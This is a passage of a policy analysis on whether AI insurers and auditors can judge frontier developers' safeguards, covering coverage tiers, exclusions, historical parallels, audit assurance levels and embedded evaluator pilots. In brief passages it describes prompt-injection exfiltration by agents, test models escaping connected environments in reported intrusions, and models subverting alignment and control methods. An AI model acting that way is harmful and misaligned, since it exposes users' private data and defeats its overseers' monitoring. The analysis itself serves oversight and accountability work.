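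|---|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met | Barely met |
| One policyholder's loss is independent of another's | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met | Only if the policy sets one |
| Both sides can accept a premium | Met | Not met | Only for a small part of the loss |
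| No intentional act or moral hazard | Met | Met | Partly met |

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. It matters in the last column because the developer decides how to run its own tests. Developers' losses are only partly independent because developers use similar methods and sometimes the same outside tester.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, as the market stood in May 2026, and sorted the threats into four tiers:

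- Some insurers openly cover the threats in the top tier, such as false answers and model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.
- "Silent" exposures sit in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, so the two sides may not learn who pays until there is a claim.
- Insurers have deliberately excluded the threats in the third tier.
- Conventional private insurance can't easily handle the threats in the last tier.

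The last tier includes an AI agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages to the outside world. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted material that make the agent send out the private data. The paper recommends that companies remove one of those three abilities before they consider insurance. An insurer that refused to cover any agent with all three would be condemning a common design, whatever rival firms did. But the paper found no product that appeared to price the design directly.

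The range of cover available is also a poor guide to where harm is occurring. A companion study matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. These counts are based on insurers' advertising, and the policies themselves may cover less.

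### High prices, conditions and refusals

An insurer may quote every developer a high price because safeguards are weak, capital is scarce or estimates of the risk are uncertain. Developers can't learn from the price alone which reason applies or what they could do about it.

A condition of cover is much more informative than a price or a refusal. An insurer that will cover developers only if they isolate their tests has identified a missing precaution. If it sets the same condition for every applicant, it has rejected the industry's custom, at least as a basis for insurance. This is the closest an insurer comes to ruling on whether an industry's safeguards are adequate, and firms can learn from it what to change, which they can't from most court verdicts.

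In the example, though, the insurer has little reason to set that condition. Isolation would save it $200,000 a year in expected claims, which might not pay for one good engineer to check that the tests were isolated. The insurer would also risk losing the developer as a customer by requiring it to spend $50 million. A developer will accept such a demand only if it badly needs the policy, for instance because large clients or the law require one.

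Insurers sometimes take a customer's word that it has met a condition. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it protected important accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that the manufacturer used this protection only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy. The condition let Travelers avoid paying even though it had not made the customer safer.

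### Whether a refusal condemns the safeguards

The public can learn something from a refusal. Developers know their own safeguards and would gain by showing an insurer that they work. If no insurer will cover the developers, they have failed to persuade anyone with money at stake to take on the risk at a price the developers would pay.

Insurers cover dangerous activities when they can predict the losses. They sell life insurance to smokers because they know roughly how much sooner smokers die. They may refuse a safer activity if they can't estimate its risk, if many policyholders would suffer losses together, or if one loss could ruin the insurer.

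Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses a $10 million policy each, and each business has a 1% chance of a total loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. Now suppose that all the businesses rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, and that they all lose everything if it fails. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must now be ready to pay $10 billion at once. It might refuse to sell any of these policies, even though each business is no more likely to have a loss than before.

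Correlated losses can reflect on safeguards in one case, when developers all rely on one barrier or one outside tester. That shared reliance is itself a weakness, as the incidents at Irregular's customers showed. An insurer that refused to cover the developers until some of them changed testers or added a second barrier would be objecting to the industry's practice.

An applicant can find out why an insurer refused by changing the coverage it asks for. An insurer worried about the size of a loss should accept a policy with a low limit. One worried about losses at many developers at once should be willing to cover a single developer. If the insurer still refuses, but agrees once the developer isolates its tests, it objected to the missing safeguard. If it refuses even then, it may not know how to judge the risk.

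### The exclusions and the specialist policies

The exclusions that insurers have introduced so far fail this test because they don't depend on safeguards. Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can add them to a general liability policy, which covers a business against claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The clauses remove cover for some or all claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, introduced a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, which it calls an absolute AI exclusion. Leung and colleagues judged that it excluded 39 of the 55 threats they considered.

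An exclusion of this kind applies to a bakery with a chatbot as well as to a company that builds frontier models, regardless of whether they have excellent safeguards or none. Leung and colleagues call exclusion "a market response, not an insurability finding", because other insurers openly cover many of the same threats.

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators, who check whether it is lawful and clear. A regulator that approves an AI exclusion allows the insurer to stop covering AI-related losses, but does not examine any developer's safeguards. Even approval by every state would not be a finding that the AI industry's safeguards are inadequate.

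Specialist insurers are selling the cover that others are removing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla, which sells AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover to firms that pass an audit against its own standard. Some AI risks can therefore be insured in small amounts, but $50 million is one twenty-thousandth of the loss in the invented example. The products also mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI applications.

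Even supporters of AI insurance recommend refusing some risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Its many authors include people from AIUC, the insurer QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't all endorse every claim. The report nevertheless advises insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider, at least for now. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could lead to claims from many businesses at once. Because the exclusion is based on this correlation, it would apply even to a provider with very good safeguards.

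The report also gives a reason to doubt that underwriters judge safeguards strictly. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, but underwriters seem at least as optimistic as the businesses they insure.

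### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed its view of its own insurance on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned sale of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that, besides the warning about insurers' capacity that Nolan quoted, the filing warns that insurers may lack the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes a plainer admission that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

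Companies put almost anything that might go wrong into such filings, partly because shareholders can sue over omitted risks. The passage also gives Anthropic's opinion of insurers, so it doesn't show what insurers think of Anthropic, which is the question here. If Anthropic is right about insurers' capacity, the loss is too large for them to pay. If it is right about their expertise, they can't tell good safeguards from bad ones, so their refusal would reveal little about the safeguards' quality.

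Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without limit. Insurers normally avoid such promises.

### Anaesthesia

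Insurers have occasionally helped to show that an entire profession was taking too little care. In the early 1980s, few American anaesthetists routinely used pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, or capnographs, which measure the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. Without them, an anaesthetist might not notice for several minutes that a patient had stopped getting air.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims in 1985. For *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989), John Tinker and colleagues reviewed 1,175 claims from 17 insurers. They judged that extra monitoring would have prevented the injury in about 32% of the 1,097 claims with enough information, and that using a pulse oximeter and a capnometer together would have prevented 93% of those injuries. The reviewers knew how each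 case had ended, so hindsight may have raised the figures, but they had identified a cheap precaution that much of the profession had omitted.

Harvard's teaching hospitals had already made minimum monitoring standards compulsory in 1985. They jointly owned their malpractice insurer, which was paying heavily for anaesthesia claims. John Eichhorn counted ten major accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the change and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three, so the improvement could have been luck.

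National figures also show a fall in anaesthesia deaths, but they are disputed. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine reported that deaths had fallen from about one in 5,000 patients in the early 1980s to one in 200,000 or fewer. In 2002 Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist who examined hospital records, put the rate at about one in 13,000. Trout and colleagues credit the claims project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. That seems fair if the doctors who drew the conclusions share the credit. Better drugs and training also helped.

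The project worked because insurers had more than a thousand similar injuries to study and manufacturers already sold devices that could prevent them. Insurers of frontier developers could learn from intrusions in the same way if they pooled their records, but they would have no records of a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because insurers had to consider it before they had any record of serious accidents. In 1956 an executive of the insurer Liberty Mutual told Congress it was reasonable to ask whether the country should permit such a large hazard at all, if it really existed. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers formed pools and offered $60 million of cover, less than 1% of that amount.

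Congress treated the gap left by reluctant insurers as a shortage of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. If frontier developers say they can't get enough cover, a government could respond in the same way and weaken the developers' incentive to be careful.

Safety improved more visibly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer, owned by its policyholders, to cover their property. The insurer would cover only members of the institute. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Federal regulators tightened their own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the insurer caused.

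The utilities also had a strong reason to watch each other, because another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The law now makes them share the cost of an accident too. Insurers provide the first $500 million of liability cover, and if an accident costs more, operators must contribute up to about $166 million for every reactor they run. This brings the total cover to more than $16 billion.

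### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel in subject matter, but its record is weaker. American cyber insurers paid out about 67% of premiums in claims in 2020 and 66% in 2021, as ransomware spread. After they began requiring multi-factor authentication and better backups, the figure fell to about 45% in 2022, according to the association of state insurance regulators.

Those precautions probably prevented some attacks. But insurers had also raised their prices, by an average of 130% in the US at the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh. If prices double and claims stay the same, the share of premiums that insurers pay out halves, even though no customer has become safer. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransom payments worldwide also fell in 2022, but then roughly doubled to more than $1 billion in 2023.

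In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), legal and policy scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff see cybersecurity as a warning against relying on lawsuits and insurers to make a complicated technology such as AI safe. Their earlier work with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), gives part of the reason. In more than 60 interviews, they learned that lawyers often ran the response to a breach and discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, so that plaintiffs could not obtain it. Insurers often paid for this arrangement and then had little to learn from, whereas the anaesthetists had studied their failures together.

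Trout lists further complaints from sceptics of insurance, including that insurers encourage box-ticking and underprice risks to win customers. These are serious problems for a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients, none of which it can afford to examine closely. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have a handful of clients and could send engineers to each. But the developers would have to let the engineers in, and the insurer would need a reason to pay for the work.

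### Trout's model

Trout tries to explain why insurance made some activities safer and others more dangerous. In his model, moral hazard leads policyholders to take less care, while the "regulatory effect" leads them to take more, because insurers adjust premiums, monitor customers, set conditions, pay for safety research and sometimes lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm overall only when the regulatory effect is larger.

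The balance depends on the size of the loss. A developer with $100 billion would lose everything in a trillion-dollar catastrophe whether or not it had a $2 billion policy, so the policy barely affects its incentives. The policy would, however, cover a $1 billion accident in full. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point would be worth $10 million a year to an uninsured developer, but an insured one would have no financial reason to take the precaution unless the insurer rewarded or required it.

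Insurers can improve safety only where firms would otherwise take too little care. Trout argues that customers already put some pressure on a developer whose product harms them, but bystanders have no such influence. His other reasons for expecting too little care are that rivals can copy safety research, firms are racing for market share, founders are overconfident, and one firm's accident could ruin the industry's reputation. He therefore expects insurance to help most with large accidents that harm bystanders. His example, written a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, was a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

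He doesn't expect insurers to do much about the gap between what the largest developers could pay and what a catastrophe would cost. The $200,000 discount in the example suggests he is right. He has more hope for what an insurer could learn, fund and require.

Research funded by insurers can identify a weakness across most of an industry and explain it, which a premium can't do. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which introduced a crash test in 2012 in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 midsize luxury cars tested earned a rating of good or acceptable, although all 11 were legal to sell. The institute published the reason for the poor results, and carmakers then strengthened their designs.

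### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout doubts that developers will voluntarily buy enough catastrophe cover, so he proposes that the law require it. The mandate would require a large amount of cover, but only for catastrophes, leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. He would like it to lead to a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual. A single insurer would not have to relax its conditions to keep customers from leaving for a competitor, and it could pay for research that benefits all the developers.

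The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurance companies owned by the one firm they insure. Otherwise a developer could set one up, pay it premiums and technically comply with the law, while the money stayed within the group and no outsider examined the tests. If the captive held real money, it would at least guarantee victims some compensation, but it would not give anybody independent a reason to object to the developer's safeguards.

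Harvard's hospital insurer was a captive too, but it had several owners. When one hospital's anaesthetists injured patients, the other hospitals shared the cost. A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers would share losses in the same way.

Trout discloses that he works for AIUC, which could gain from wider demand for AI insurance, and says the company did not fund the research. His proposal has some independent support from a study he cites, Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on Texas oil and gas producers. It found that environmental performance improved after the state required producers to provide financial guarantees, partly because small producers with poor records left the industry. But insurers understood the risk of leaking wells much better than anyone understands the risk of an AI catastrophe.

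### Whether the insurer would insist on isolation

Even a mandate to carry a large amount of cover might not give the insurer enough reason to demand expensive safeguards. If each developer had to carry $20 billion of cover, roughly the commercial limit, isolation would save the insurer $2 million a year per developer. Because the insurer would be a mutual owned by the developers, each would be voting to spend $50 million of its own money for that saving.

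The stronger financial reason would be the harm to the rest of the industry. Suppose a catastrophe at one developer would lead governments to restrict all five and wipe $1 trillion from their combined value. Isolation at one firm would save the group $100 million a year. A developer acting alone would count only its own share, perhaps $20 million, and decline to isolate its tests. A mutual could require all five to isolate their tests and leave each better off, much as the nuclear utilities protected their shared reputation through joint inspections.

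This works only if the developers believe the estimates. If they all think the risk is a tenth of its true size, their mutual will probably underestimate it too, and it will adopt the industry's usual practices as its conditions of cover. Leung and colleagues see moderate moral hazard in member-owned pools because the members control the underwriting and the safety standards. Outside directors, or reinsurers with money at stake, could make the mutual stricter. So could a law that set minimum conditions of cover, though a regulator would then decide whether the safeguards were adequate and the insurer would enforce that decision.

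Critics also doubt that anyone can price the risk. Nuclear insurers faced the same difficulty and partly avoided it by holding back a share of each premium and refunding it about ten years later if claims stayed low. An AI insurer could do the same to make an inaccurate price less unfair to developers, but it would still have to decide which safeguards to require.

If the law required cover that no insurer would sell, developers would have to stop, possibly because of a shortage of capital that had nothing to do with their safeguards. A legislature that wanted a halt could vote for one openly, though some people would welcome a halt on any grounds. More probably, the government would provide the missing cover itself. Leung and colleagues rank a government backstop as the option with the highest moral hazard, and suggest that private parties should bear part of the loss. The government could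 also refuse its guarantee to any developer that did not isolate its tests. Congress had a similar opportunity to set conditions in 1957, when it gave the nuclear industry a guarantee more than eight times as large as the cover insurers had offered.

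## What an outside auditor can conclude, and who pays for the answer

An insurer or government that requires isolation needs someone to check that developers comply. An outside auditor can do this before any harm occurs, and can read records that a developer would never publish. How the audit is set up determines whether the auditor can also conclude that the whole industry does too little.

Four things define an audit: the criteria the auditor checks the company against, the access the company gives the auditor, the evidence the auditor collects and tests, and the stated confidence, meaning how far readers can rely on the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for outside work that verifies a developer's safety claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Developers and their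 critics argue mostly about access, but an adequacy finding depends at least as much on the criteria.

### Why all five developers pass

Suppose an auditor visits the five developers in the invented example. Each has promised in its policy to test its models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, but none of the policies mentions isolation. The auditor reads every log, interviews the staff and finds that all five keep their promises. All five correctly pass, and better access would only make the auditor more certain of that result.

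Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies by their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. In the example, none of these requires isolation. They concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and that frontier AI has no agreed detailed criteria yet. They suggest that experts write extra criteria for new risks, work that standards bodies might take on.

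To judge whether safeguards are adequate, an auditor would need a criterion that doesn't come from the developers' own conduct. One candidate is the cost comparison, which would require the auditor to collect different evidence: what isolation costs, how much of the risk it removes, and how large the risk is.

The size of the risk is the hardest to establish, but the auditor may not need an exact figure. If isolation costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss, it is worth buying whenever the yearly chance of that loss without isolation is above 0.01%. The auditor could report that connected testing is inadequate for anybody who puts the yearly risk above one in 10,000. This conclusion is weaker than a flat verdict but much easier to defend. Readers who think the risk is lower could reject it, and the developers would know which number to dispute.

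The developer would also have to agree to be judged this way, and few companies would pay someone to criticise a practice that no rule forbids. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to choose their own measures and widen their inquiry when they find a problem, but a developer that negotiates each contract separately can refuse them that freedom.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rate the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with the highest level of confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

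| Level | Length | Likely cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

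At AAL-1, auditors examine a single AI system. They run their own tests on several versions of the model, with its safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They might find that the model can write working attack code. They rely on the company's statements for most other matters.

An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed both failures that came to light in summer 2026. Most of the Hugging Face intrusion came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit of a released product would not have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests had no internet connection, and an auditor who relied on its word would have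 repeated the error.

AAL-2 auditors spend months at the company and draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They study several systems, read unredacted safety documents and records of past incidents, and interview staff in different departments. They also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

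One of OpenAI's teams had noticed warning signs in late May, so an AAL-2 auditor who interviewed the right people might have heard about them before July. A missing safeguard is often much easier to find than the rare accident it should prevent. If each of the three intrusions Anthropic reported in July occurred in a single run among the 141,006, an auditor who checked the records of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. But an auditor who tried to reach the internet from inside the faulty test environment would have found the open connection at once.

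At AAL-3, auditors stay for years and can examine any system, decision or internal message that bears on safety. They also account for the company's computing power, so that it can't hide a large training run. They would detect most concealment, and Brundage and colleagues say the remaining doubts would mainly concern very sophisticated deception and weaknesses that the whole industry shares, such as unknown flaws in the best alignment techniques. Even an auditor with this much access could therefore be unable to tell whether the industry's best methods work.

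AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper models this level of confidence on arms control and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an AI safety agreement.

The five developers in the example could pass at every level, because even an AAL-4 audit would only prove beyond doubt that they test on connected networks, as their policies allow. Cost doesn't prevent a better audit, since even several million dollars a year is small compared with the $50 million that isolation costs.

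The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Its many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess developers and could gain from wider demand for audits. Not every author endorses every claim.

### METR at Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits.

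A later review shows that an auditor can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how its staff used the models. METR (2026) replied that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR was criticizing Anthropic's evidence, not finding its safeguards inadequate.

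METR had much deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. The assessment was close to an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

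METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

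Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models, so outsiders cannot tell how much METR's review contributed.

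No reader of the public report could have made this correction, which is a strong argument for giving auditors private access. But METR was still measuring Anthropic against a threshold Anthropic had written.

On 15 October, while the study was under way, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

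The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because a bank can't ask its government examiners to leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection and adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

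Gyges wrote in September, before METR contradicted Anthropic's account of its own progress. The November review is good evidence that these ties don't stop METR from criticising Anthropic in public. It doesn't resolve the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and nobody can see any criticisms METR's staff chose not to make.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

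Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them, whether during training, testing or use inside the company. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms more fully. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce controls the rest of its report and can reveal which requests OpenAI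 refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was one of these. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public would not. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" what employees have.

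Some safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

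The restriction on conversations is serious because staff often know about problems that nobody has written up. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor who could talk freely to both the team that saw the early warning signs and the people who handled the later outage might have connected the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

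### One auditor at several developers

METR and Apollo could each find a serious fault at OpenAI without learning whether other developers have it too. An auditor that works with many developers can notice what they all leave out. If one auditor had asked every developer in spring 2026 who ran its hacking tests and what would happen if a model escaped, it could have learned that several relied on Irregular and had no second barrier.

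METR tried an assessment of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each participant, then a public report on all of them after they had approved which non-public information it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a developer is about to release a model.

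An auditor in METR's position could find that no developer isolates its tests and report this without ranking the companies. But taking part is voluntary, and each company decides whether its confidential information can be published. If three of five developers withheld permission, the auditor could report only that the other two didn't isolate their tests, and readers might think the problem was confined to those two.

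### The White House Accord

Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Its voluntary commitments include a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic noted when it announced METR's access.

On 3 December the White House gave dates for putting the Accord into practice, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

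A promise to hire an auditor does not settle what the auditor will check, what it may see, or whether it can publish a conclusion the company dislikes. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards. Unless the standards arrive early, each company and its auditor will first have to agree on their own criteria, and the easiest to agree on are the policies the company already has.

The pledge allows for "auditors or evaluators". An auditor judges whether a company meets some criterion, but an evaluator may only measure what a model can do. A company could therefore keep the pledge by paying for a few weeks of model testing, which would not establish whether its safeguards meet any criterion.

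Two of the six companies had named outside assessors before the White House announced the deadline. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has its four pilots and, according to Mowshowitz, presents them as fulfilling the Accord. He thinks this is plausibly right, which shows how little the pledge requires. The other four companies have until the end of December.

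A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own. Companies may still take it seriously, because the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. They therefore have a reason to appoint an auditor on time, but little reason to choose a demanding one.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Critics of AI audits often say that an auditor can't be honest about a company that chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this claim on industrial polluters in India.

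The state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to hire a private firm for a yearly audit. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and reported it to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

The economists worked with the board and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly selected 233 factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

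Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor inventing a passing number would naturally put it.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

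Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The board could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the owners of the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because it introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The fixed fee was also higher than the usual price, so auditors could afford to do the work properly. The experiment is still unusually direct evidence that how a company hires an auditor can change what the auditor reports. Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment for the whole scheme in 2015.

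### What would carry over to AI

AI audits at the end of 2026 have few of the features that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR and Transluce at the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Agreement with the developer |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | None from the developer, apart from computing |
| Repeat measurements | Random back-checks | No regular system |
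| Reason for access | Legal duty to have an audit | Voluntary agreement |
| Criteria | Legal pollution limits | Mostly the developer's own claims and tests |
| Who can act on a bad result | The pollution board | Mainly the developer |

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies, but they still need the companies' permission to assess future models. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who want that access may feel pressure to soften their findings. Their position resembles that of auditors under Gujarat's old system, except that they fear losing access rather than a fee, and without access they have nothing to report. Paying assessors centrally can't remove that pressure, but a law requiring developers to admit auditors they had not chosen could. The European AI Office can already appoint independent experts to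 evaluate a model.

Central payment still matters for auditors that can't rely on donations. Accounting firms have often depended on the companies they were supposed to check, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry might pay instead, but don't yet recommend any of these. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, a levy to audit all five developers in the example would need to raise $25 million, only a tenth of what they would spend on isolation.

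Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers and not many more assessors. Some assessors would have conflicts with particular developers, and over a few years each assessor might audit nearly every developer. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the assessor it expected to be most lenient.

Back-checks would work well for facts, such as whether a network is connected to the internet. Two teams that test this separately should get the same answer, and if they don't, one has made a mistake or lied. But two honest teams could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. A back-check would then show that the estimate was uncertain without showing which auditor to trust.

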